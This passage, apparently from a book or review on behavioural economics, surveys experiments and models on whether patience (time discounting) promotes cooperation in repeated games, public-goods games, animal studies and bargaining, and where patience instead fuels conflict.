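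Despite this objection, these experiments can still test repeated-game theory, in which a continuation probability has the same effect as a discount factor. But the objection means they cannot show whether people's own discounting affects their cooperation. The same is true of the trades over time that Agranov and colleagues observed. A related problem, raised in *A note on payments in the lab for infinite horizon dynamic games*, is that paying people for all rounds, or for one round drawn at random, can give them different preferences over outcomes from those in the game under study.

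Kim kept the play in one session and spread out the payments instead. He had 226 students at Brown University play 20 repeated prisoner's dilemmas, with a continuation probability of 0.75 and payoffs of T = $5, R = $4, P = $2 and S = $1. One randomly drawn game determined their earnings. In the weekly condition, students received the first round's payoff that day, the second round's a week later, and so on. In the monthly condition, the payments came a month apart. A third condition also paid monthly but delayed the first payment by a month, which should remove the effect of present bias.

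Kim (2023), in *The Effects of Time Preferences on Cooperation*, the published article on this experiment, reports that both changes had the predicted effect. Students cooperated more with weekly payments than with monthly ones, and more when the first payment was delayed. The dissertation gives these rates of first-round cooperation:

| Payment | First game | Last game | All 20 games |
|---|---|---|---|
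| Weekly, starting today | 67% | 84% | 83% |
| Monthly, starting today | 74% | 68% | 71% |
| Monthly, starting in a month | 79% | 90% | 83% |

Here too, the differences emerged only with practice, and none was statistically significant in the first game. When Kim counted every round instead of only the first, the advantage of weekly over monthly payment shrank to 72 against 63 per cent and was no longer significant. The advantage of delaying the first payment was significant, at 77 against 63 per cent.

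The size of these effects is puzzling given the students' measured patience. Their money choices gave an average discount factor of 0.90 over a week and 0.87 over a month. Multiplied by the continuation probability, these become 0.68 and 0.65, well above the thresholds for grim trigger (0.33) and risk dominance (0.5). A student should cooperate if she thinks there is at least a 24 per cent chance that her partner plays grim trigger, using the weekly figure, or 26 per cent, using the monthly one. Such a small difference is unlikely to change cooperation by 12 points unless many students' beliefs fell between those two values. Some students may discount far more steeply than the average, or the payment schedule may have influenced them in a way that the formula leaves out.

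Present bias raises a similar difficulty, because doubt about the later payments may have looked like it, even though Kim paid everyone through Venmo to make all the payments equally convenient. Students showed almost no present bias on average, with a mean β of 0.98 over a week and 1.01 over a month, but 30 per cent had a monthly β below 1, which indicates present bias.

Random assignment makes it likely that payment timing caused the differences between groups, but it does not show that a student's own discount rate would have predicted her choices. In an online appendix, Kim (2021) reports no statistically significant link, at the 5 per cent level, between a student's β or δ and whether she cooperated at the start of her first game. The students also made all their choices in one sitting, so they never had to decide again when the next payment fell due, which is when a present-biased person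 would abandon her plan. Kim examined that situation in a separate online study with one round a week.

### A computer that always plays grim trigger

In all these games, people may defect because they doubt their partner. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026) removed that doubt by telling participants that they were playing a computer programmed to follow grim trigger. The researchers quizzed everyone on what this meant and displayed the computer's next move before each choice. Because the partner was a computer, participants had little reason to act out of kindness or to worry about their partner's beliefs.

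With payoffs of 120, 75, 30 and 15 points, the critical continuation probability was 0.5. To maximize their expected score, players should have cooperated in every round when the probability was above 0.5 and in none when it was below. In the main experiment, 100 students and 149 online workers played 24 games each, at six continuation probabilities between 0.1 and 0.7.

Cooperation rose gradually with the probability instead of jumping at 0.5. Among students, first-round cooperation was 10 per cent at a probability of 0.1, above half at 0.4 and 76 per cent at 0.7. Among online workers, it rose from 26 to 74 per cent over the same range. Duffy and colleagues calculate from the pooled data that cooperation with human partners would rise from 46 to 56 per cent among inexperienced players, and from 16 to 63 per cent after 25 games. The students' stronger response suggests that doubt about the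 partner explains some of the weak response in ordinary experiments.

But removing the doubt did not make people play well. Only two of the students and one of the online workers made the best choice every time. Three students did so in a later group of 101, who faced probabilities of up to 0.85 in blocks that made learning easier.

More than half of each group cooperated at least once after defecting, which could only lose them points because the computer would never cooperate again. Others cooperated for a few rounds and then defected, apparently expecting the game to end soon, although it was equally likely to end after every round. This became more common with practice, rising from 10 per cent of the students' games in the first half of the main experiment to 14 per cent in the second. In a game between two people, an observer might mistake cooperating after a defection for forgiveness,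 and defecting after a few rounds of cooperation for a loss of trust.

Such mistakes make it risky to infer how much weight people give the future from whether they cooperate. An observer who assumed that everyone played optimally would conclude that the students who cooperated at 0.4 gave the next round a weight of at least 0.5, and that the quarter who defected at 0.7 gave it a weight below 0.5.

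Duffy and colleagues also asked people how willing they were to give up something today to benefit more later. Overall, the answers had no significant link with cooperation in either group of the main experiment, students or online workers. They then split each group by scores on seven puzzles designed to tempt people into a quick wrong answer. Among students who solved four or fewer, each extra point of self-rated patience went with about 4 percentage points more cooperation. Among low-scoring online workers, the increase was 3 percentage points and only marginally significant. There was no link among high scorers in either group.

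Participants' earnings did not depend on when in the session they scored their points, so impatience gave them no reason to defect. Duffy and colleagues suggest that people with a weaker grasp of the game fall back on expectations formed outside the laboratory, and that self-rated patience reflects those expectations. High scorers responded more to the continuation probability. The correlation is not proof that patience sustains cooperation. If their explanation is right, a patience questionnaire can predict cooperation even in a game where discounting plays no part.

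### Delaying only the cost or only the benefit

Patience can affect cooperation even when people meet only once, if the benefits take time to arrive, as they do when countries cut emissions. Kölle and Lauer (2018), in *Cooperation, Discounting, and the Effects of Delayed Costs and Benefits*, studied this case with 248 participants in groups of four. Each person had 20 tokens to keep or put into a common pot. The experimenters doubled the pot and divided it equally, so each contributed token returned half a token to every member, including the contributor. With no delays, a self-interested player contributes nothing.

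The money from kept tokens and the money from the pot each arrived after either one day or twelve months. Participants also chose between €50 after a day and larger sums after a year, and the number of times they chose to wait served as a measure of patience:

| Kept tokens paid after | Common pot paid after | Average contribution | Correlation between patience and contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
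| 1 day | 1 day | 9.6 tokens | 0.04 |
| 1 day | 12 months | 4.6 tokens | 0.39 |
| 12 months | 1 day | 16.4 tokens | −0.55 |
| 12 months | 12 months | 10.2 tokens | −0.11 |

Delaying the benefit cut contributions by 52 per cent, and delaying the cost raised them by 71 per cent. Delaying both made no significant difference, as expected if people discount both by the same factor, which then cancels out. Patient people contributed more than impatient ones when the benefit came late and less when the cost came late. When both came at the same time, the two groups contributed about the same, and the correlations (first and last rows) are not significant. Depending on the payment dates, a researcher could have found that patience increases cooperation, reduces it or is unrelated to it.

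Other experiments also found that people cooperate less when the benefits are delayed. Kölle and Lauer cite one by Cary Deck and Salar Jahedi in which a two-week delay reduced cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma from 63 to 45 per cent, and one by Jennifer Jacquet and colleagues in which a seven-week delay reduced cooperation by 23 per cent in a repeated group game.

Self-interest and discounting together cannot explain these results. The median participant's money choices imply a yearly discount factor of about 0.76. When the cost is delayed by a year, each token contributed costs that participant 0.76 in present value and returns 0.5, so a purely self-interested person would still contribute nothing. Yet 71 per cent of participants in that condition contributed all 20 tokens. Many of them presumably cared about fairness or the others' earnings, and the delay lowered the present cost of contributing.

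Participants also expected others to contribute more when the cost was delayed and less when the benefit was delayed. To test whether these beliefs fully explained the changes in contributions, Kölle and Lauer asked people what they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the rest of the group. Even with others' behaviour fixed, delaying the benefit lowered contributions by 1.6 tokens and delaying the cost raised them by 3. *Understanding Cooperation in an Intertemporal Context* (Kölle and Lauer, 2020), a later version of the paper, adds that the delays changed how closely people followed their views of what one ought to contribute, but not the views themselves.

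In a second study, the researchers measured how much the pot's return had to change to cancel out the delay. When the benefit came a year late, they had to raise the return by 92 per cent to bring contributions back to their level without delay. When the cost came late, they could cut the return by 52 per cent. If discounting were the only cause, these figures would imply yearly discount factors of 0.52 (1/1.92) and 0.48, both far below the 0.76 from the money choices. But people were also reacting to what they expected of others, so a discount factor calculated from their contributions makes them look more impatient than they are.

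### Blue jays that had to wait for their food

Animals rarely cooperate in laboratory prisoner's dilemmas. In *Prisoner's Dilemma and the Pigeon*, Green, Price and Hamburger report that pigeons generally defected against a computer, whether it played tit-for-tat or chose at random. Blue jays also failed to cooperate in an early experiment, but Stevens and Stephens (2004) recount that the birds cooperated readily when the payoffs offered no temptation to cheat.

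*Discounting and Reciprocity in an Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Stephens, McLinn and Stevens, 2002) tested whether steep discounting prevents cooperation. The experiment housed 16 jays in pairs, with the two birds in adjoining compartments. One bird in each pair chose freely between two perches, while the other, the "stooge", could hop only where a computer directed it. The free bird received 4 food pellets for mutual cooperation, 6 for defecting on a cooperator, 2 for mutual defection and none for cooperating with a defector.

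A jay that defects once against a tit-for-tat stooge gains 2 pellets now and loses 4 on the next play. Defecting is worthwhile if the jay values food on the next play less than half as much as food now. Stephens and colleagues cite estimates that the first second of delay can remove as much as half of a food reward's value, so an ordinary jay might well defect.

To weaken the discounting, the researchers let the food build up. In some treatments the pellets dropped into a transparent box, where the bird could see them but not eat them until it had completed four plays. Against a tit-for-tat stooge that begins by cooperating, four cooperations earn 16 pellets and four defections earn 12. Because all the pellets arrive together after the fourth play, defecting no longer gets a hungry bird food any sooner. In the other treatments the birds ate after every play. The stooge played tit-for-tat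 in half of the treatments and always defected in the rest, and each of the eight free birds experienced all four combinations in random order.

Before each treatment, the researchers used different payoffs to get the birds cooperating, then switched to the prisoner's dilemma and observed about 1,000 free choices. Cooperation stayed high only when the food accumulated and the stooge played tit-for-tat. It fell towards zero when the stooge always defected, whether or not the food accumulated. When the stooge played tit-for-tat but the birds ate after every play, three of the eight kept cooperating and five drifted towards defection.

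The pattern fits the theory, in which neither patience nor a reciprocating partner is enough alone. Because the experimenters controlled the stooge's moves, the box cannot have worked by making the partner more cooperative. The free birds did not play tit-for-tat themselves, since they cooperated about half the time right after the stooge had defected on them. Accumulation mainly made them more likely to return to cooperation after defecting. Stevens and Hauser (2004) stress how specialised the circumstances were, and wild jays seldom have to finish four encounters before they can eat.

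In a preliminary experiment, Stephens and colleagues confirmed their prediction that accumulation reduced discounting. But the box may also have helped the jays learn that defection yields little food over a run of plays, because a bird that watches its pellets pile up can see the combined result of several choices. Like the monkeys that seemed to overlook the wait after a drink, the jays may have looked impatient partly because they had not worked out the consequences of their choices. An opaque box would delay the food equally but hide the running total, so comparing the two boxes would help separate these explanations.

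## Whether more patient people cooperate more

The students and jays in these experiments cooperated more when a researcher made the future count for more. But a discount rate is only useful as a measure of cooperation if people who already discount less also cooperate more under the same conditions. Researchers test this by measuring each person's discounting, having the same person play a cooperation game, and correlating the results. The correlations range from almost zero to above 0.4, and in a few studies more patient people cooperate less.

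### Games against a computer

Andrew Harris and Gregory Madden found one of the strongest links between patience and cooperation, first reported in Harris's *Delay Discounting and Performance on the Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (2001). The 35 participants chose between immediate and delayed sums of money, then played 40 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against a computer that followed tit-for-tat, with payoffs of T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 1. Those who discounted delayed money more steeply tended to defect more often. Log k correlated at 0.415 with how often they defected, so the two measures shared about 17 per cent of their variance. The sample was small, so the correlation is a rough estimate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.09 to 0.66.

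Harris took the prediction from the psychologist Howard Rachlin, who saw cooperation with a tit-for-tat player as a kind of self-control. Suppose both sides have just defected. The participant can defect again and get 2 points now, or start cooperating and get 1 point now and 3 in every later round. That looks like a choice between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later.

The time scales are very different, though. With these payoffs, a participant should keep defecting only if she values points in the next round less than half as much as points in this one, and the rounds are only seconds apart. The participant in the earlier $80 example, whose k was 0.0083 a day, gives a reward ten seconds away a weight of about 0.999999. Someone with a k a thousand times higher would still give it 0.999. Discounting of the next round's points therefore can't explain why steep discounters defected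 in this study. Some other trait that goes with steep discounting must have produced the correlation.

In *The Relationship Between Temporal Discounting and the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, Yi, Buchhalter and colleagues (2007) found the same result in a very different group, 31 people who abused prescription opioids. The participants answered questions about hypothetical money and played 60 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against tit-for-tat. Those who preferred delayed rewards cooperated more.

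In a 2005 study, Richard Yi, Matthew Johnson and Warren Bickel had students play against tit-for-tat and, as a control, against a computer that moved at random. Cooperating with a random player never brings a reward, so if patience helps people wait for the benefits of reciprocity, it should predict cooperation only against tit-for-tat.

Later accounts of the results differ. *Impulsiveness and Selfishness from the Standpoint of Discounting* (Yagi, Ito and Saeki, 2015) reports that the discount rate also correlated at −0.44 with cooperation against the random player in some conditions, a result Yi and his co-authors set aside because most conditions showed no such correlation. *Average player traits as predictors of cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma* (Al-Ubaydli, Jones and Weel, 2014) reports that people who discounted future losses more steeply cooperated *more* against tit-for-tat.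 Both accounts may be right, because the study measured discounting in several ways. But with several measures and two opponents, some correlations would probably reach significance by chance.

In all three studies, participants knew they were playing a computer, so concern for the other player can hardly explain why patient people cooperated. It is more likely that they were quicker to notice how the computer responded, or better at resisting the extra point.

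### Repeated games between people

Douglas Davis, Asen Ivanov and Oleg Korenok looked for a link between patience and cooperation with human partners. In their 2016 study, 92 students at Virginia Commonwealth University played 13 repeated prisoner's dilemmas and 13 rounds of matching in a repeated pricing game, both with a continuation probability of 0.93. A week later, 87 of them returned for tests of patience and other traits. The researchers measured patience by how often, in ten choices, a student preferred a slightly larger payment in a week to $18 that day.

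To guard against chance findings, the researchers counted a link only if it appeared in both games with the same sign. Patience had no such link with how often a student cooperated, either in the first round or overall. It did predict lenience, which means cooperating again after a partner defected in the first round. That result disappeared when the researchers corrected for having tested 180 coefficients.

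Patience predicted the behavior of pairs somewhat better. Replacing a player who never chose to wait with one who always did raised the frequency of mutual cooperation by about 10 percentage points in the prisoner's dilemma and 20 in the pricing game. The link held for the less patient partner's score but not for the more patient partner's. This would be expected if players used grim trigger, because cooperation then fails if either player's patience is below the threshold. After the correction, however, the link was significant in only one of the two games.

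Other researchers disagree about what these results show. Kim cites the study as finding no robust correlation, while *Patience predicts cooperative synergy* (Espín, Correa and Ruiz-Villaverde, 2019) cites it as evidence that patient people cooperate more.

Davis and his co-authors also tested whether students planned ahead. Each student chose a branch of a decision tree, a random draw moved her along it, and she then chose again before a final draw. To pick the better branch at the start, she had to work out what she would choose later. Planning ahead had no consistent relation to cooperation. The test is crude, because half of those who guess will pick the right branch, but it comes closer to measuring foresight than a choice between two stated payments.

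Al-Ubaydli and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.0003) between patience and cooperation among 167 participants at George Mason University. Participants played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with one partner and made 20 choices between $10 the next day and a larger sum in a week. A sample of this size gives a confidence interval of roughly −0.15 to 0.15, which rules out a correlation as large as Harris and Madden's estimate but not a small one. The patience test could not detect present bias because both payments were in the future. The players also knew which round was the last, which removes the usual theoretical reason for patient players to cooperate.

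Patient and impatient people can respond differently to a partner even when patience and cooperation are uncorrelated overall. Among the 37 players who had defected on a cooperator in the first round, each standard deviation of extra patience was associated with a 27-point higher chance of cooperating in the second. Among the 36 who had cooperated with a defector, it was associated with a 43-point lower chance. Patient players thus tended to copy their partner's first move. This would lead them to cooperate more with cooperators and less with defectors, and the two effects could cancel out in an average. The groups were small and these were two of many comparisons, so the results need to be replicated.

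In this experiment, intelligence predicted cooperation better than patience did, but only at the level of pairs. If both players scored one standard deviation higher on a reasoning test, both cooperated in about 32 per cent of rounds instead of 22. Their average patience made no significant difference. The same participants also played a stag hunt, in which both players do best by choosing the ambitious option together, but either can choose a safe option alone. In that game, a pair's average patience predicted success, while its average intelligence did not. Yet a player in a stag hunt gains nothing by betraying a partner who chooses the ambitious option, so she doesn't need patience to resist doing so.

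### One round a week

All of these experiments ran the game in one sitting. Kim instead recruited people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for online work, and had them play a single repeated prisoner's dilemma with one round each week. A participant who defected got more money that week but risked losing money in later weeks, so how much she discounted later payments could affect whether she cooperated.

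People with more present bias cooperated less, as the theory predicts. Participants' discount factors were unrelated to cooperation, which surprised Kim. Participants stated a plan in the first week, and those whose preferences were consistent over time were less likely to deviate from it. People whose measured preferences changed during the experiment were more likely to end a cooperative relationship.

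The lack of a link between δ and cooperation need not contradict the theory. If most people's weekly discount factors were well above the threshold for sustaining cooperation, the differences between them would matter little. Present bias could still matter, because it lowers the weight a player gives to all later rounds each time she decides. But what looked like present bias may have been doubt about the later payments. A participant who doubted she would be paid might also expect her partner to defect, and would then defect too, even if she had no present bias.

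Kim notes other limits. Participants played only one game, so they could not learn from earlier ones, and they may have worried that their partner would not come back. Their β and δ also predicted who dropped out and when, so those who remained in later weeks were not a random sample of those who started. This makes the later rounds harder to interpret.

### Fishing grounds and student teams

People who fish in shared waters face a similar choice outside the laboratory, because whatever they take now reduces later catches for themselves and everyone else. In *A field study on cooperativeness and impatience*, Fehr and Leibbrandt (2011) compared how Brazilian fishermen behaved in experiments with how they treated their fishing grounds. Those who were more cooperative in the laboratory exploited the grounds less, and so did those who were more patient. The researchers treat cooperativeness and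 patience as distinct traits, each related to conservation. A patient fisherman may spare young fish because he wants to catch them later, whether or not he cares about his neighbours.

They measured patience with a single choice between two chocolate pralines now and three in two hours. *Time Preferences and Natural Resource Extraction Behavior* (Javaid, Kulesz and colleagues, 2016) used real payments and a finer scale with fishers in Zanzibar, and found the opposite pattern. The study analysed 188 people who had answered consistently, and measured extraction by income per hour of fishing and by how much each person took in a five-round game in which groups of six shared a fishery.

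Present-biased fishers earned less per hour, which the researchers interpreted as taking less from the sea. In the version of the game that paid the benefits of conservation two weeks later, patient fishers took more than impatient ones. The difference between a fisher with a two-week discount factor of 1 and one with a factor of 0.5 was about a tenth of the maximum. Discounting predicts the opposite, because patient people should be more willing to wait for the benefits of conservation.

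Javaid and colleagues suggest that patient fishers invest more in boats and gear, and so catch more. That could explain why patient fishers have higher incomes, but gear made no difference to how much anyone could take in the game. Their other explanation, differences in cognitive ability, fits the game results better, since someone who understands the game well will see how much she can gain by taking more. Part of the result may also come from how patience was measured. The average two-week discount factor was 0.63, which would make money a year away almost worthless, so many fishers were probably short of cash or doubted that the later payment would come.

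Espín and colleagues studied teamwork among 96 students at the University of Granada, who solved economics problems alone and then in groups of three, with bonus marks for the best scores in each part. They defined a group's "cooperative synergy" as 1 minus the ratio of its members' average individual score to their average score in the group. A group whose members averaged 3 points alone and 6 together would have a synergy of 0.5.

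Across 29 groups, higher average β and higher average δ both predicted higher synergy. A 0.1 increase in a group's average β was associated with a 0.26 increase in synergy, which averaged 0.33. Patient students had not scored significantly better when working alone, so ability alone doesn't explain the result. It may still have little to do with resisting temptation, since group members shared a goal and could talk freely, and patient people may just listen better or argue less.

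### Games played only once

In a game played once, with all the money paid at the same time, patience gives a self-interested player no reason to cooperate. If patient people still cooperate more in such a game, repeated-game theory cannot explain why.

In *Patience is a virtue* (Curry, Price and Price, 2008), each member of a group of four could put any part of $5 into a common account, which followed the same rules as the common pot in the earlier experiment with delayed costs and benefits. Contributors lost money, but people with lower discount rates contributed more, with a correlation of 0.27. Curry and colleagues had predicted this from reciprocal altruism, in which people help now to receive help later, but their game gave nobody a chance to return a favour. A general trait might explain both the patience and the cooperation, but participants were also in the same room, and patient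 people may have cared more about their reputation after the game.

Most other experiments of this type found weaker links or none. Bryan Jones and Howard Rachlin asked students hypothetical questions in 2009. Fehr and Leibbrandt compared their fishermen's choice of pralines with contributions in a one-shot game. In 2012, Antonio Espín and others let players pay to punish each other after contributing. The experiment with delayed costs and benefits included two conditions in which both arrived on the same date:

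| Experiment | Measure of patience | Link with contributions |
|---|---|---|
| Curry and colleagues | Choices with real money | r = 0.27 |
| Jones and Rachlin | Hypothetical money | Not significant |
| Fehr and Leibbrandt | Two pralines now or three later | Positive, not significant |
| Espín and others, with punishment | Money choices | Positive, not significant |
| Costs and benefits both after a day | Choices with money | r = 0.04, not significant |
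| Costs and benefits both after a year | Choices with money | r = −0.11, not significant |

The results in the table are consistent with a small positive link, but give little support for one as large as 0.27. They also show how much the conclusion depends on which studies are included. Espín and colleagues mention two of these null results in a footnote and still call the evidence for a positive effect "rather robust". They add that they know of no study with a negative link, although Javaid and colleagues had reported one three years earlier.

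Patience may relate more closely to how people punish than to how much they give. In the 2012 experiment, patient cooperators tended to punish free-riders (players who contributed little). Impatient people who punished were more often free-riders themselves, and seemed to punish to get ahead of others. But Cavalcanti and Leibbrandt (2017) found that fishermen who chose more impulsively in a laboratory task said they were more willing to denounce others for breaking fishing rules. Denouncing a rule-breaker helps the whole group, so in this case impatience was associated with behaviour that supports cooperation.

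The one-shot ultimatum game gives a similar result. One player proposes how to split a sum, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. *Short- and long-run goals in ultimatum bargaining* describes earlier evidence that impatient people refuse more offers. Refusing means giving up immediate money, so a simple preference for immediate money can't explain it. Espín and colleagues suggest that beating or punishing someone brings quick satisfaction, while the satisfaction of helping a group comes later or lasts longer. On this account, discounting applies to feelings as well as money and could affect choices even in a game with no future rounds. The account is difficult to test because researchers can use it to explain a choice without first showing when the satisfaction arrives.

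### Whether patience and generosity have a common source

Another possibility is that people who care about their future selves also care about other people. Psychologists study the second kind of concern through social discounting, the fall in the value of a reward as its recipient becomes more socially distant. They ask participants to imagine a list of 100 people, from the closest at number 1 to a stranger at number 100, and measure how much money they would give up for the person at each position N. The answers usually follow a hyperbola:

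v = V₀/(1 + kN).

Here V₀ is the undiscounted value and k is the social discount rate. With V₀ = $80 and k = 0.05, someone would give up about $76 for the closest person, $40 for the twentieth and $13 for the stranger. The measure is somewhat related to real behaviour. *Unselfish traits and social decision-making patterns characterize six populations* found that people known for extraordinary acts of altruism valued the welfare of socially distant people more than a comparison group did.

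The formula for social discounting has the same form as hyperbolic discounting of delay, with social distance in place of time. The shared form is not itself evidence of a link, because curves with the same shape can have different causes. Rachlin and Jones proposed that both kinds of discounting depend on how far a person's sense of self extends, whether to her own future or to other people. Story, Kurth‐Nelson and colleagues (2020) state in *Social discounting of pain* that the two discount rates correlate across individuals when people choose between rewards. In Jones and Rachlin's study the correlation was 0.28, so the rates share about 8 per cent of their variation.

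Yagi and colleagues tested the idea with 98 students, who believed they were playing another student in the next room. In each round, a student could keep a varying sum or put 1,500 yen into a shared box, which the two players split equally. A computer made the other player's choices, following tit-for-tat for 38 students and sharing at random for the other 60. The researchers found the sum each student valued as much as sharing and used it to calculate a social discount rate, with the number of people sharing in place of social distance.

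Social and delay discounting correlated at 0.32 with the random partner and at −0.09 with the tit-for-tat partner. If patience helped people to earn a partner's cooperation, the correlation should have been stronger with tit-for-tat, so the result favours a common source for both kinds of discounting. Yagi and colleagues suggest that most students learned to share with the tit-for-tat partner, which left too little variation for a correlation to appear. The difference between the two correlations is only just significant.

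The 0.32 correlation could also have come from students who misunderstood both tasks, without being either impatient or selfish. Sharing always returned 750 yen to the student who shared, so a purely self-interested student facing the random partner should have kept any sum above 750 and shared otherwise. The average student switched at 752 yen, but some switched at around 200, meaning they would take 200 yen for themselves over an option that paid them 750. That is probably a mistake, though a few may have wanted to deprive the partner. Students also had to calculate in the delay task, because waiting used up "energy" that cost money to restore.

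The effects of delay on generosity only partly fit the theory of an extended self. *Delaying rewards has greater effect on altruism* describes an experiment by Yi and others in which people became more generous when a reward for themselves and a reward for someone else were postponed by the same time. This makes sense if a person's future self is a little like a stranger to her, since delay then lowers the value she places on her own reward more than on one that was going to a stranger anyway. But in the experiment with the common pot, delaying both the costs and the benefits by a year left contributions about the same.

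*Intertemporal prosocial behavior*, a 2024 review, reports that choices about altruism follow a different pattern over time from purely personal choices and lack their usual present-biased inconsistency. If patience and generosity came from the same process, people should be present-biased about giving too. The evidence therefore suggests that the two traits overlap somewhat, but not that a single trait makes people both patient and generous.

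### Why the studies disagree

Most of these experiments paid participants at the end of the session, which Kim objects to, so they could not have detected the effect that repeated-game theory describes. Their correlations, whether zero or positive, are therefore not evidence for or against the theory. Kim's weekly game is the clearest exception among the prisoner's dilemmas, and only present bias mattered in it.

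Something else must explain the positive results, and intelligence is a plausible candidate because more intelligent people tend to discount less and may understand the game better. In Al-Ubaydli and colleagues' sample, intelligence and patience correlated at only 0.07, so intelligence would have produced almost no link between patience and cooperation. That may be why they found none, but Harris's report includes no intelligence test for comparison.

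Self-control might also explain why some individuals cooperate more than others. A person may value next week's reward highly and still act before thinking about it. Chia and Dubois (2017), in *Impulsiveness does not prevent cooperation from emerging but reduces its occurrence*, separated this trait from discounting in zebra finches. They paired birds by impulsive action, meaning difficulty in holding back a response, and had each pair take turns in a prisoner's dilemma. Self-controlled pairs reached high levels of cooperation by following a forgiving version of tit-for-tat, while impulsive pairs cooperated less. If people are similar, a measure of self-control might predict cooperation where a discount rate does not.

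Errors in measuring patience can explain only a little of the disagreement. At the average reliability that Gelino and colleagues found, a true correlation of 0.4 would appear as about 0.33, which is still far from zero.

Small samples probably matter more. With 35 participants, a correlation has to be at least 0.28 to pass the one-tailed significance test that Harris used. If the true correlation is 0.1, a study of that size can reach significance only by overestimating it by a factor of at least 2.8. Journals and researchers tend to prefer significant results, so early studies may have been published because they happened to overestimate the link. The larger George Mason sample showed a correlation of zero, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it, because the game and the opponent were also different.

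A common source of patience and generosity would be hard to detect. Suppose delay and social discounting correlate at 0.3, and social discounting correlates at 0.5 with contributions in a one-shot game. If patience is linked to contributions only through generosity, the expected correlation between them is 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.15. A study would need about 350 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. To test the repeated-game explanation as well, the same people would have to play a repeated game with payments weeks apart, in which the discount factor needed to sustain cooperation falls within the range of their own. If patience predicted cooperation only in the repeated game, the likely reason would be that more patient people place more value on later rounds.

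## When patience makes agents less cooperative

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a defector gains at once and loses later, so patience favours cooperation. Many conflicts have the opposite timing. A country that starts a war, or a firm that takes a rival to court, accepts heavy losses now in the hope of a stronger position for years afterwards. Patient agents have more reason to choose aggression in these cases because they give more weight to the later gains.

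The same arithmetic covers both cases. Suppose one option costs c more than another now and brings g more in every later round. It pays if gδ/(1 − δ) is at least c, or

δ ≥ c/(c + g).

With c = T − R and g = R − P, the formula gives the grim-trigger threshold from earlier, where cooperating has the lower immediate payoff. If attacking has the lower immediate payoff instead, the formula gives the lowest discount factor at which attacking is worthwhile.

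### Fighting to end a dispute for good

In *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?*, Skaperdas and Syropoulos (1996) modeled conflict over time and showed that agents who value the future more can waste more of their resources. In *Conflict, Settlement, and the Shadow of the Future*, McBride and Skaperdas (2009) studied rivals who can also make peace, and tested the prediction in a laboratory.

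In their experiment, two rivals compete for a prize worth 100 points in every round. Each spends 30 points a round on "enforcement", which stands for arms or lawyers, and they can't make a binding agreement to stop. If they split the prize, each gets 50 − 30 = 20 points a round. If they fight, each has an even chance of winning, and the fight costs the winner another 30 points. The loser drops out permanently, while the winner collects 100 points in each later round and no longer needs to spend on enforcement.

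For the pair together, a fight costs 30 points now and saves 60 in every later round. The threshold is therefore 30/(30 + 60), or one third. Above it, each rival expects to do better by fighting. The 72 participants, mostly undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles, chose between "split" and "flip" (a coin toss that stood for the fight), and the toss went ahead if either player wanted it:

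| Continuation probability | Expected points from splitting | Expected points from fighting | Choices to fight | Pairs that split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 5 | 27% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 55 | 63% | 13% |
| 0.75 | 80 | 155 | 66% | 8% |

The difference in choices between 0.5 and 0.75 is not statistically significant, but the rates at both are far above the 27 per cent in games with no future.

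Patience leads to fighting here because armed peace uses up resources and the loser of a fight cannot recover. If the rivals could trust each other to disarm, each would get 50 points a round, or 200 expected points at a continuation probability of 0.75, compared with 155 from fighting. The threats behind the folk theorem cannot enforce disarmament, because a rival who has lost everything cannot punish the winner. The participants had no way to disarm and made only one choice per game, so they could not build trust either. The experiment therefore shows that people respond to these incentives, but not that patient rivals would fight if they had other options.

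Patience also makes peace more expensive when rivals choose how much to spend on arms. In one version of the model, where a fight destroys half the prize, raising the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.95 roughly doubles what each side spends. McBride and Skaperdas argue that similar incentives operate in lawsuits, where a court victory can deter later claims, and in civil wars, which have lasted more than seven years on average since 1945. After that long, both sides should know each other's strength, so misjudgement is a less convincing explanation for the fighting.

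### Holding out for a better deal

Patience can also delay an agreement that both sides want. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) models two states that bargain over which of two treaties to adopt, then play a repeated prisoner's dilemma under the chosen treaty. Each state prefers a different treaty, and bargaining ends when one gives in.

Suppose cooperation is worth 1 a year in total, and the treaties divide it 60–40 in favour of one state or the other. Until they agree, each state loses 0.5 a year. In any equilibrium where delay is possible, each state gives in at an unpredictable moment, at a rate that leaves the other indifferent between waiting and conceding. If x and y are the better and worse shares for the first state, c₁ and c₂ are the yearly losses and r is the discount rate, then the expected delay, if neither gives in at the start, is

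(x − y)/(r[1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)]).

With these numbers it is 0.2/(1.8r), or 1.1 years at a discount rate of 10 per cent and 5.6 years at 2 per cent. Patient states hold out longer because they give more weight to the better treaty's future benefits and because conceding today is hardly better for them than conceding next month.

States also need patience to keep a treaty. If both are so impatient that they would cheat, neither has a reason to bargain seriously. Patience thus makes agreements easier to enforce but slower to reach, so after five years, moderately patient pairs of states might have the most treaties. Patient states don't consider their longer delay worse, because at either discount rate in the example, the expected wait takes up 10 per cent of the total weight a state gives the future.

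In a different bargaining model, which Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982, patience changes who gets what without causing any delay. Two players divide a prize worth 1 by taking turns to make offers, and each rejection postpones the next offer by one period. Let the first proposer keep x, and let the second player keep y whenever she proposes. Each offers the other just enough to make waiting pointless:

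1 − x = δ₂y and 1 − y = δ₁x.

Substituting for y gives the first proposer's share:

x = (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂).

Suppose one player has a discount factor of 0.9 and the other 0.8. If the patient player proposes first, she keeps 0.2/0.28, or about 0.71. If the impatient player proposes first, he keeps 0.1/0.28, or about 0.36, and leaves her 0.64. She gets more in both cases because she loses less by rejecting an offer. If the players could exchange offers almost instantly, with the same discounting per unit of time, who proposes first would stop mattering and she would get about 0.68.

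In Rubinstein's game, the players agree on the first offer, however patient they are. They know each other's discount factors and can propose any division, while Fearon's states can choose only between two treaties. Patience has no effect on cooperation in Rubinstein's game if it is measured by whether players reach agreement, but patient players are less cooperative if it is measured by how much they leave for the other side.

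### Learning programs that attacked their rivals

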